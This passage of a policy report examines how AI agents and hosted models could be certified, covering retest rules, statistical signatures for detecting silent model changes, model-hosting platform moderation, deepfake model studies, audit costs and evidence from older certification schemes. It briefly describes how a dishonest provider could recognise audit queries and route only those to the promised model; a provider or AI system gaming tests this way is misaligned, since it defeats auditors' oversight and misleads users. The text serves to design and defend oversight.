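A voluntary scheme can be more specific than the EU rule. For the refund agent, it might use this table:

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New colours in the chat window | None | The agent receives the same text |
| Refund limit lowered from $200 to $100 | None, if declared in advance | Auditors tested the higher limit |
| New owner of the software company | Notice | Responsibilities may change |
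| New returns policy of the same type | Notice | The shop remains responsible for its content |
| Rewritten system instructions | Partial retest | Identity checks and refusals may change |
| Filter replaced or switched off | Partial retest | Harms that the filter blocked may return |
| Agent connected to email | Partial retest | Attackers can send long messages and attachments |
| New tool that changes accounts or moves money | Full retest | It may combine with existing tools |
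| New model, or further training of the old one | Full retest | Any behaviour may change |
| Refund limit raised to $20,000 | Full retest under a stricter limit | Each failure costs far more |
| Site opened to teenagers | Full retest with an add-on for minors | The earlier tests covered adults |

A partial retest should cover fewer harms but use as many conversations for each harm as a full test. Showing that wrong payments are rarer than one in 1,000 still takes 2,995 independent conversations without a failure, even if only one sentence in the instructions has changed.

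The scheme owner should finalize the table in advance, and the certification body should decide doubtful cases, since a company facing a costly retest has an incentive to call a change minor. Each new version should also be compared with the version that auditors tested, not with the previous one. Otherwise, a company could replace all of the agent's instructions through twenty small edits without triggering a retest.

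### Confirming that customers get the tested product

All of this assumes that the certification body hears about changes, but the software company may not know that its rented model has changed. Researchers have developed statistical signatures to detect such changes from outside.

One way to detect changes in a language model is to track the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial model services every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the reply. These fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over 24 samples. They found 37 suspected changes in more than four months. The method costs about $0.14 a year per service at the prices they assumed.

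That is 0.86 changes per service per year. If changes came at random at this rate, a rented model would have a 58% chance of changing during a 12-month certificate and a 19% chance of changing between quarterly tests. But the 19 OpenAI services showed no changes, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with openly available weights. None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

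Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned these probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts where the model was almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. An unchanged model keeps switching between the two, but even a small alteration can break the tie, so that the same word appears every time. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

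A signature can change because of new hardware as well as a new model, so an alert should lead to a retest, not an automatic suspension. The auditors also have to record the signature during the certification tests, or they may monitor a model that nobody tested. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test queries and send only those to the promised model, and an "x" sent every hour would be easy to recognise.

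*API-TAIL* (2026) instead uses ordinary prompts to detect providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the promised model had written it, then counts the replies that stand out from the batch. A check takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of checks on any honest service. But in one setting, with requests like those of ordinary users, it never detected a switch to the model's previous release on the developer's own platform. It also requires a copy of the promised model, which rules out most closed models.

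**Configuration records** cover the parts of the agent that the software company controls. Sensiba notes that AIUC-1 auditors review production code, configuration and logs. They could also compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one character is altered, from the instructions, tool definitions and limits. The deployment system would recompute the hash after every update and report any mismatch directly to the certification body. This would catch a higher refund limit in the payment code, which might not change the agent's text or its signature.

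Two cases from 2025 that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite show what such records can and cannot catch. People or faulty updates changed the system instructions of the Grok chatbot on X three times. A hash of the approved instructions would have exposed each change immediately. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. A company using Claude in its product would have seen no change in its own configuration, so it could have noticed the problem only from Claude's answers.

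Unannounced tests can find such problems. Testers open ordinary customer accounts, buy cheap items and ask for refunds, sometimes under false pretences. The shop agrees to this in its contract, but neither the shop nor the software company knows the dates. If the agent now fails in 5% of such conversations, 59 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A test this small can catch a badly broken agent, but renewing a certificate takes far more conversations.

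### Why the interface matters

Suppose testers ask a chatbot about voting deadlines through the interface that programmers use to connect their own software to the model. Many of the answers are wrong, and the developer objects that some of the chatbot's safeguards work only on its website.

If the developer is right, the tests covered a product that most voters don't use. The reverse mistake is more dangerous for the shop, because a chatbot that passes on its developer's website may lack the website's safeguards when it runs inside the refund agent.

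The same model can behave differently even behind the same type of interface. *API-TAIL* notes that honest providers use different settings for randomness and repetition and add their own default instructions, usually without documenting them. Auditors should therefore test through the interface that customers use. If they need the developer interface to run thousands of conversations, they should repeat a sample through the customer interface and publish both sets of results.

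### How long a fault can go undetected

A fault lasts longest if it appears just after a check. If every check is certain to find it, the worst case is:

> longest time undetected = time between checks + time to get the result

The following figures are based on three assumptions. Yearly and quarterly tests take two weeks to produce a result. Continuous checks use hourly signatures, which need a day of samples to show a change and another day for someone to confirm it. For the last column, fraudsters reach the shop's $2,000 daily refund limit every day.

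| Checks | Longest time undetected | Largest loss for one shop |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 379 days | $758,000 |
| Quarterly | 106 days | $212,000 |
| Continuous | 2 days | $4,000 |

Tests miss faults. If each independent test has a 50% chance of finding a given fault, it takes five tests to reach a 97% chance of finding it. Five tests take about five years if they are yearly and nearly 16 months if they are quarterly.

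The continuous figure is the most misleading of the three because it applies only to faults caused by a change in the model. A signature can't reveal a fault that predates it, or a new trick that works on an unchanged agent. In either case, the fault can last until the next retest, and longer if the testers don't think of the trick. The continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-3 would need to check what a system does as well as whether it has changed. For the refund agent, the shop could compare each day's refunds with the parcels customers have returned, which would expose many wrong payments whatever their cause.

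## Whether model hosting platforms should require certification

The company that makes the refund agent can apply for a certificate, pay for retests and report changes, but many AI models have no company to do this. A student may train a model at home, upload it to a hosting platform and forget about it while thousands of people download it. The platform deals with both the student and the people downloading the model, so it could refuse to host models without a certificate. App stores already set conditions for the apps they carry, known as listing rules.

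Requiring certification would probably be worthwhile for a few hundred popular new models a year. For the millions of others, it would cost far too much, and ordinary moderation would do more good.

### What Hugging Face and Civitai require today

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest model host, had over 2.9 million models in July 2026. The platform's content policy bars non-consensual sexual content and all sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Before uploading a model, users must also "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, recorded August 2026).

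Hugging Face added this duty after warnings from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. If the company learns that an uploader has broken the new terms, it has to act, and the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. Australian standards also require reporting tools and systems to deter misuse, according to eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026). But Hugging Face's new clause doesn't specify which steps are appropriate or require uploaders to provide proof, so it is only a first-party promise.

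Most models come with a model card, a page on which the developer describes the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21% had a policy on acceptable uses. The licences rarely limit use either, since 61% of the models had a permissive open-source licence that leaves almost no room for such limits. About three quarters had fields on safety, but these often contained little more than a general warning. More popular models weren't better documented, so a high download count doesn't show that anyone has checked the model.

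Uploaders can also gate a model, requiring people to accept its terms and share their contact details before downloading it. Gorwa and Veale pointed out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024) that hosts didn't verify these details, which made the gate partly "friction theatre".

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a model, and the report opens a public discussion. The company can remove the model or suspend the account. Older Hugging Face guidance also lists milder responses, such as making the model less visible, asking the uploader to make it private, or gating it.

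Protect AI, an outside firm, scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. This is the closest the platform comes to a third-party certificate, but the scan doesn't test what the model will write or draw, and a clean result only suggests that the file won't harm the user's computer.

Civitai specialises in models that generate images and video. In July 2024, it told Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, that it used automated filters, human reviewers and digital fingerprints of models it had removed. Its rules became much stricter in 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai first banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm, under pressure from payment processors. In May it banned all models made to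 depict real people, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that it also cited new laws. A copy of Civitai's announcement mentions work on standards for verifying consent, which might allow such models to return with a kind of certificate of the person's permission, though not of the model's behaviour.

Neither platform's published rules require a certificate from an independent body, and no other large model host appears to require one. GitHub, which hosts models among other software, bans projects designed to create intimate images of people without their consent. According to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub judges each project in context, including how its owner configured and marketed it.

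### Why a model is harder to moderate than a photo

In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model, GPT-4chan, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for hate speech, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested that the model could stay online with more warnings and without its one-click demo. Staff later blocked access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

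Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and content, and that hosts have trouble with each.

A model is content because people can get information out of it. Researchers found that GPT-J, the model Kilcher started from, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine facts into something that no single source contained, such as a biography that links a person's job to posts from their student years. Unlike a photo, a model file doesn't show moderators what it contains when they open it. They see only numbers, and have to guess which questions would bring out illegal or private material.

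The same model can help one person detect hate speech and another produce it. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a host could judge: the use the developer intended, misuse that has already happened, and uses that are possible or likely. A model's title and description usually reveal its intended use. Establishing actual misuse requires following what happens outside the platform, and establishing possible uses requires assessing what the model can do.

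They conclude that hosts can't examine "all the models, for all the harms, all the time" by themselves. They suggest templates, which they call evidence packs, for what a complainant should submit about a harmful model. Certification would bring in outside analysis before anyone complains, at the developer's expense instead of the victim's. But it would mainly help with possible uses that a model's description doesn't advertise. If the description advertises abuse, a moderator can remove the model without a test.

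### What researchers found on the platforms

Much of the measured harm comes from models whose listings show what the models are for. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, before the site banned models of real people. They found 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The 2,804 uploaders averaged 12 models each, but one had uploaded 975.

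The researchers also labelled by hand 15,349 models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families, all with at least a modest number of downloads. About 2,080 were designed to depict identifiable people, and 96% of these targeted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them and Hugging Face 197. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so the figures show what uploaders offered and how often people downloaded it, not how many abusive images people made.

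Civitai's moderation worked much better where the company put more effort into it. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for producing photorealistic depictions of minors, which Civitai prohibited, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines which video models people use for sexual content. It covers ten families of open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download), each with over 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. It counts search results for each family in six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's content.

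Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the results for sexual video models on Civitai and the archive, and for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. The 94% mostly reflects Wan's general popularity, because Wan also accounted for 91% of the other videos there. On Reddit, its share was 40% in the sexual forums and 16% in the others, which points to particular demand for it in the sexual forums. Search results are a rough measure of use, and the researchers had to assume that people choose the same models for non-consensual videos as for other sexual ones. Still, the concentration matters for certification, because it is feasible to test ten families of base models but may not be feasible to test thousands of variants.

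In the widest study, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026, *Monet*) searched eight hosts for image models that uploaders advertised for harmful purposes. They took 99 search terms from the hosts' policies and used an AI model to label the results from their descriptions. On a sample of 500, its labels were 90% accurate when checked against those of two human experts. The search found 23,947 models, dating from October 2022 to May 2026.

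"Harmful" here covers anything that at least one of seven hosts bars or restricts, so the total includes legal adult content and many models of copyrighted cartoon characters. The researchers also counted every version and copy separately. They generated images with 170 of the models to test whether the models worked as advertised. For their advertised purpose, the models scored 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 3.07 for the base models. The difference is modest because the base models already produced a good deal of harmful content.

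One archive site listed 8,318 of the models. Civitai had already removed 997 of these, or 12%, but they were still available through the archive. That is about 4% of all the models in the study. Removing a model from a platform therefore doesn't end its circulation, and neither would refusing to list it without a certificate.

These three studies are good evidence that hosts should moderate more, but weak evidence that they should require certification. If a model bears an actress's name and its description promises nude pictures, a moderator can identify the problem without an audit.

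Bouchaud and Semenzin come closer to making a case for testing. They studied Spaces, the demos on Hugging Face that let people run a model in a browser. In June 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had an AI model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for harmful content, and none checked users' requests. They then prompted nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated photo, and seven did.

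They also ran image-editing Spaces for a week, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. The share of sexual requests could be lower for image editing in general, because people who want such images may seek out new Spaces, but the researchers had not advertised these Spaces for sexual use. A tester would have found the problem within minutes, even though a moderator would have seen nothing wrong in the descriptions. By the end of July, the European Commission was examining the findings, according to Brandstätter (2026).

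### Google Play's independent security review

eSafety compares model hosts to app stores, because both act as gatekeepers. Google Play, the main store for Android apps, has a working arrangement for independent checks. The App Defense Alliance, an industry group that Google helped to found, bases its tests on a public standard for mobile app security. The developer picks an authorised laboratory and pays it. If the app passes, its page in the store can state that it has had an independent security review.

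Apps don't need the review to get into Google's store, but since November 2023 Google has shown people who search for VPN apps a banner explaining the badge. In January 2025, it added a "Verified" badge for VPN apps, which requires a deeper review as well as at least 10,000 installations, 250 user reviews and 90 days in the store. VPN apps were a sensible place to start because they handle all of a user's internet traffic and the user can't see what happens to it.

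The review covers the app's security and doesn't verify the developer's statements about data use. There appears to be no published evidence that reviewed apps have fewer breaches or leaks. Even if they did, the review might not be the cause, because developers who apply may already be more careful than others.

Google also requires an outside security assessment for some apps that want broad access to people's Gmail. Developers who store this data on their own servers or transmit it through them have to pay for the assessment and renew it regularly. When Google announced the rule in 2018, it estimated the fee at $15,000 to $75,000 or more. Some small developers protested that they couldn't afford it, and cheaper options followed. Google can enforce the rule because an app without approval loses access to the mail, whereas a model host can't cut off access to a model that somebody has already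 downloaded.

### Four possible rules

| Rule | Who must apply | Who pays | What happens to adapted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary badge | Nobody | The developer | No badge without a certificate of their own |
| Higher ranking for certified models | Nobody, but others lose visibility | The developer, with grants for volunteers | Ranked by their own certificate, not the base model's |
| Certification above a threshold | Developers of very popular or very capable models | Companies for themselves, a shared fund for volunteers | Need a certificate once they pass the threshold themselves |
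| Certification for specified harms | Developers of models that could cause a listed harm | Companies for themselves, the host for demos it promotes | Need new tests for that harm, however few people download them |

**A voluntary badge**, like the one Google Play has for most apps, could help a business choose between two language models, and a host could introduce it within months. It would do almost nothing about abuse, because someone who uploads models for making fake nude images of classmates won't apply for a badge, and the people who download them won't care whether they have one.

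**Ranking certified models higher** gives developers a stronger reason to apply for certification. Hosts already have the tools to do this, since they make some models less visible after complaints. But certification then becomes a way to buy attention. A large company can easily pay $30,000 to appear above a better model by two graduate students. A filter that shows only certified models would be fairer, because users could choose whether to turn it on.

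Requiring certification only above a threshold concentrates the effort where many people would benefit. Downloads are easy to count, but a model passes a download threshold only after people have downloaded it. A capability threshold can apply before release, but someone has to measure the capability first. Lawmakers often use computing power as a substitute for that measurement. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's rules for the most capable models start at 10^25 training operations and California's at 10^26. Such thresholds make little sense for intimate images, since a model that can undress people in photos needs far less computing power than a frontier language model.

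**Certification for specified harms** fits the evidence best. A host could start with models that generate or edit realistic pictures of people and require the add-on for sexual content. The rule would also suit European law. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe an EU ban, due to take effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing non-consensual intimate images. An independent test could help a developer show that its safeguards are reasonable.

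The host would have to decide which models could cause a listed harm. It could base this on the type of model, such as "image editing", rather than the developer's description. Some harmless models would then need tests, including one that only colours old landscape photographs, so the rule should allow a quick exemption for models that can't produce people.

### Certifying open-weight and adapted models

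Open-weight models are easier to certify than the refund agent in one respect, because a downloaded file stays the same while a rented model can change without its users noticing. The certificate can include the file's hash, so anyone can check that they have the version the auditors tested.

Downloadable models are hard to certify because users control all the software around the model file. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's 2022 image model, came with a filter for sexual images, but people who ran the model on their own computers could turn it off. Kamachee and colleagues blame its later misuse partly on training data that contained a substantial amount of sexual material. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2, released the same year, only on its own servers and behind several filters. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of particular people.

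Auditors should therefore test an open-weight model without its filters. They should also train it further, up to a stated budget, to see how much it costs to restore a harmful ability. The certificate might state that the model couldn't produce realistic nude images of a person in a photo, even after $500 of further training. Many current models would fail this test. Auditors could accurately certify those only as hosted versions, where the host runs the filters and users can't remove them.

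Adapted models need separate rules for different kinds of change:

- An exact copy has the same hash, so it keeps the certificate.
- A compressed copy, which runs on cheaper hardware, should behave almost like the original. A short comparison test can confirm this.
- A model that someone has trained further needs a full test for the relevant harms, as in the refund agent's scheme.
- A LoRA is a small file that changes a larger model when a user loads the two together. It does nothing by itself, so auditors have to test the pair, and the certificate should name both.

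LoRAs made up 95% of the models that Wang and colleagues collected. Hawkins and colleagues found that a consumer-grade computer can train one in as little as 15 minutes. Nobody will commission a three-week audit of a file made that quickly, so requiring one would in effect ban LoRAs. A host that wants to keep the harmless ones could run a cheap automated test on each upload and send only the suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Since 92% of the models in the study named their base model, the host would usually know which base model to test each LoRA with.

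### What a host can enforce

The first argument for acting through platforms is that there are few of them, while persuading thousands of anonymous uploaders one at a time would be impractical. Civitai and the archive site listed 79% of the models that Wang and colleagues found. One regulator's warnings led Hugging Face to change its terms for every account holder, and a few payment companies got Civitai to change its content rules within weeks.

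Users can't check a model themselves. A person who downloads an image editor sees a model card and perhaps a few sample pictures, but testing the model properly takes equipment, a set of prompts and someone who can judge the results.

**Displacement** is the objection with the most evidence. Civitai removed at least 50,000 models of real people in 2025, and more than 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face still hadn't banned several of the most prolific uploaders when Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* came out. Wang and colleagues similarly found that 79% of the harmful models that appeared on the archive site in April 2025 arrived the day after Civitai tightened its rules, although the timing alone doesn't prove the cause.

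These numbers can also support the other side. Perhaps nine in ten of the removed models did not resurface on Hugging Face, though some may be on sites that nobody counted. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people get around them, which is plausible because many abusers are probably not very determined. But models on the archive site averaged 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, so the archive may be widely used, though it isn't clear whether its counts include downloads from the original hosts.

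Hosts could limit displacement by sharing the fingerprints of models they remove, as Wang and colleagues recommend, but they would need to agree on what to remove. So far, only three of the 17 kinds of harmful content in the study appear in the policies of all seven hosts that have a policy: likenesses of real people, hate and extremism, and infringement of intellectual property. A shared certification rule should probably start with likenesses of real people.

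The cost to small developers is a serious problem for any compulsory rule. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that models uploaded by unaffiliated users accounted for 39% of downloads on Hugging Face, after most automatic downloads were filtered out. Many of these users earn nothing from their models, and even a light audit at $30,000, a tenth of the price of the cheapest audit proposed for frontier companies, would make them stop uploading. Companies that sell services based on open models could contribute to a shared fund that pays for these audits. Volunteers whose models stay below the threshold would owe nothing.

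A certification rule would also give hosts more power over who can publish. Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face took down satirical models that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, on the grounds that they broke a software licence. In 2023, the company took investments from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and other firms with their own AI products. It could favour its investors by accepting only certificates that suit them, or by setting stricter requirements for their competitors. To prevent this, a host should accept certificates from any accredited body, publish its reasons for each refusal and let developers appeal to someone outside the company. The host could also keep uncertified models available to verified researchers, who need to study dangerous models as well as safe ones.

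A badge can falsely reassure users. If a certified model has 3,000 adapted versions, some users will assume that the certificate covers them all, particularly when the host links each version to the original. The host can reduce this risk by displaying the badge only on files whose hash matches the certified model's. It should also avoid labelling uncertified models "unsafe", because nobody has tested most of them and many only do narrow tasks, such as sorting emails or recognising birds.

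### One rule in numbers

Suppose Hugging Face required certificates for popular new models. Longpre and colleagues counted 1.88 million models on the platform in August 2025, and by July 2026 there were 2.9 million. The total grew by about 1.1 million a year, or 3,000 a day.

Downloads are uneven across models. The 45% of models with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of the total. Half of all downloads went to the 2,875 models, about 560 a year, that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week from June 2020 to August 2025.

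The table assumes that an audit costs $30,000 and takes two auditors 15 working days, and that each auditor has 200 working days a year for audits. It applies the past proportions to new models and leaves out retests. The last row assumes that half of the top models can generate text, images, sound or video.

| New models that need a certificate | Number a year | Share of downloads | Audit cost a year | Auditors needed |
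|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.1 million | 100% | $33 billion | 165,000 |
| Those with at least 200 downloads | 500,000 | 98% | $15 billion | 75,000 |
| Those that enter a weekly top 200 | 560 | 50% | $17 million | 84 |
| Generative models that enter a weekly top 200 | 280 | Under 50% | $8.4 million | 42 |

The first two rules are impossible, since even the second would need about six times as many auditors as the UK's AI assurance industry has employees. The third is affordable, costing about four cents per download at the average rate over those five years. But much of that money would be wasted on old models that only classify text or find objects in pictures, which are among the most downloaded. The fourth rule excludes these models.

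Whether the rule works also depends on how many qualified auditors are available. If there are only 40, they can complete about 267 audits a year, which is nearly enough for the fourth rule. Under the third, the backlog would grow by almost 300 models a year, and after two years it would take more than two further years to clear. The host would then have to remove popular models through no fault of their developers or let them stay without a certificate. It should therefore find out how many auditors it can get before it sets the threshold.

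Another weakness of a download threshold is that the audit starts late. If a model enters the top 200 in its first week, people will download it for at least three more weeks before the auditors finish. Large companies can predict that a release will be popular, so the rule could require them to apply in advance. Other developers could have 90 days, during which the model's page would state that an audit is under way. If the model fails, the host can stop running it in demos and gate the download, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

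Hugging Face could try the rule first on the nine image-editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested. Full audits of all nine would cost $270,000 at the assumed price, though auditors would probably know the result for seven of them after the first prompt.

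## What older certification schemes show about safety

A platform that requires certificates for image editors assumes that certified editors do less harm. No one appears to have tested this for AI products, but researchers have compared certificates with injuries, deaths and spam in older industries. The results vary widely. One crash-test grade was associated with 70% fewer deaths, while websites with one seal were twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

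### Selection and treatment

Suppose 200 companies sell refund agents. Agents from the 100 careful companies average 10 wrong payments a month, and agents from the 100 careless companies average 30. A scheme certifies 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones without changing their agents. The certified agents then average 14 wrong payments a month and the uncertified ones 26, so the certified agents look 46% safer. This difference is a selection effect, as opposed to a treatment effect, which is the change that certification itself causes, for instance because a company fixes a fault before the audit.

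| Who gets certified | Treatment effect | Certified | Uncertified | How certified agents look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly careful companies | None | 14 | 26 | 46% safer |
| Mostly careful companies | 20% fewer wrong payments | 11.2 | 26 | 57% safer |
| Mostly careless companies | 20% fewer wrong payments | 20.8 | 14 | 49% worse |

In the last row certification works, but a buyer who avoided certified agents would be better off.

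A shop choosing an agent can use the certificate in the first row without knowing which effect it is seeing, because the certificate has predictive validity, meaning that holding it is associated with less harm. A platform or legislator deciding whether to require the certificate needs to know which effect it is. If all 200 companies had to get the first-row certificate, the average would stay at 20 wrong payments a month, and shops could no longer use the certificate to tell careful companies from careless ones.

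To separate the two effects, researchers often match each certified firm with a similar uncertified one and compare how both change over time. If injuries fall from 14 to 10 at certified firms and from 14 to 12 at their matches, researchers attribute the extra drop of two to certification. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It can still mislead if, for example, a firm hires a new safety manager who repairs the machines and also applies for the certificate.

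### Workplace-safety certificates

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing health and safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it. It closely resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in requiring processes and procedures without setting a maximum number of accidents.

The best evidence in favour of certification comes from Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* They linked 1995 to 2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that applied for certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that certification then reduced the number of injuries and illnesses by a further 20%, and the number that led to a job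 transfer or restricted work by 24%.

BSI, which sells this kind of certification, says the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces and conclusively proved the benefits. That claim is too strong, because the workplaces chose whether to apply. The injury data are also not fully independent, since the Bureau collects them from employers' own logs, and a certified employer might change how it records an injury such as a sprained wrist.

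A Danish study from the same year casts doubt on the treatment effect. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones from 2010 to 2018. The risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the certified workplaces two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study found no sign of a further fall, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out one of perhaps 10%.

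*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Interviewers asked managers about accidents in the previous two years and checked the answers against other records where they could.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
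| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In this simple comparison, only the difference in death rates was too large to attribute to chance, and certified firms had the higher rate. The difference probably means less than it seems to, because the figures appear to be averages of each firm's own rate. If so, three deaths in certified firms with three employees each would produce nearly the whole gap.

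Certified firms had fewer minor accidents after adjusting for sector and size. But certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms, and certification mattered less than sector or size.

The Spanish data also show the negative selection described in the table's last row. Across 51 branches of the economy, certification was more common where minor and serious accidents were more common, with correlations of about 0.62 for both. About 45% of construction firms held the certificate, compared with 29% in public administration and education, where accidents were far rarer. Within construction, however, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, while uncertified firms had 186. The certified firms were also larger, and larger firms tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee. Selection can therefore work in both directions in the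 same country, because dangerous industries seek certificates and the safer firms within an industry get them.

The smallest of these studies shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed three certified and three uncertified Iranian manufacturers from 1999 to 2009, covering 998 injuries, and found no overall effect. One certified company's average annual rate fell from 15.9 injuries per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards. But its rate had already fallen from 20.3 in 1999 to 9.4 in 2002, the year it was certified, so most of the improvement came before certification.

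Six companies are too few to rule out an effect as large as the one found in the United States. Another certified company averaged between eight and nine injuries a year, with yearly totals ranging from 3 to 18. A 20% reduction there would mean about two fewer injuries a year, which is too small a change to detect given that variation.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may be about when certification starts to reduce accidents. A company that wants a certificate has to find its hazards and train its staff before the auditors arrive. If accidents fall during those preparations, certification caused the fall, but a comparison of accidents before and after the certificate date won't show it. Dyreborg and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation of their result. Another is that safer workplaces apply more often, and they can't distinguish between the two with their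 data. The American estimate could include some of these early gains, depending on which years count as "before".

The studies also measured different outcomes. The American one counted all recorded injuries and illnesses, while the main Danish result concerns severe accidents. Managers may find it easier to prevent cuts and sprains than falls from a roof, but the Danish study found no drop in reportable accidents overall either. The Iranian figures came from the companies' own registers, and Ghahramani and Summala suspect that some departments didn't report every injury, perhaps deliberately after certification.

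Firms probably also differ in how they use the standard. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think many Spanish firms adopted it to improve their image under pressure from customers or regulators, and produced paperwork without changing how people worked. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) reports another positive result, from 211 publicly traded American manufacturers. Large listed companies may have more staff to put a standard into practice, but this is a guess.

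The evidence that safer companies seek certification is stronger than the evidence that certification makes companies safer. The US and Danish studies both found that applicants were already safer before certification, but only the US study found a clear improvement attributable to it. Buyers shouldn't assume the 20% applies to AI management certificates, because nobody appears to have studied whether these are linked to injury rates or any similar outcome.

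Random assignment avoids most of these arguments, as it did for the factory auditors in Gujarat. Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) covers more than 400 California firms that the state's workplace regulator picked at random for inspection. The firms hadn't volunteered, so their good record afterwards can't be explained by careful firms choosing to apply. The result shows that checking can prevent injuries, but because these were government inspections, it doesn't show that a voluntary certificate does.

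### Website trust seals

Negative selection was much clearer on the early web. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in every sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's programs on separate virtual computers and looked for spyware.

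Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at any site. Sites that spread spyware gained a great deal from such a seal, while careful sites gained little because visitors often trusted them already. None of the 28 seal holders in January 1998 were judged untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so some may have been more or less trustworthy when they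 joined.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would err towards trusting them. The first objection is reasonable, because TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict downloads or the amount of email a site could send, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests and still comply with the seal. But most visitors don't know a seal's rules, and would probably take "trust" to rule out spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

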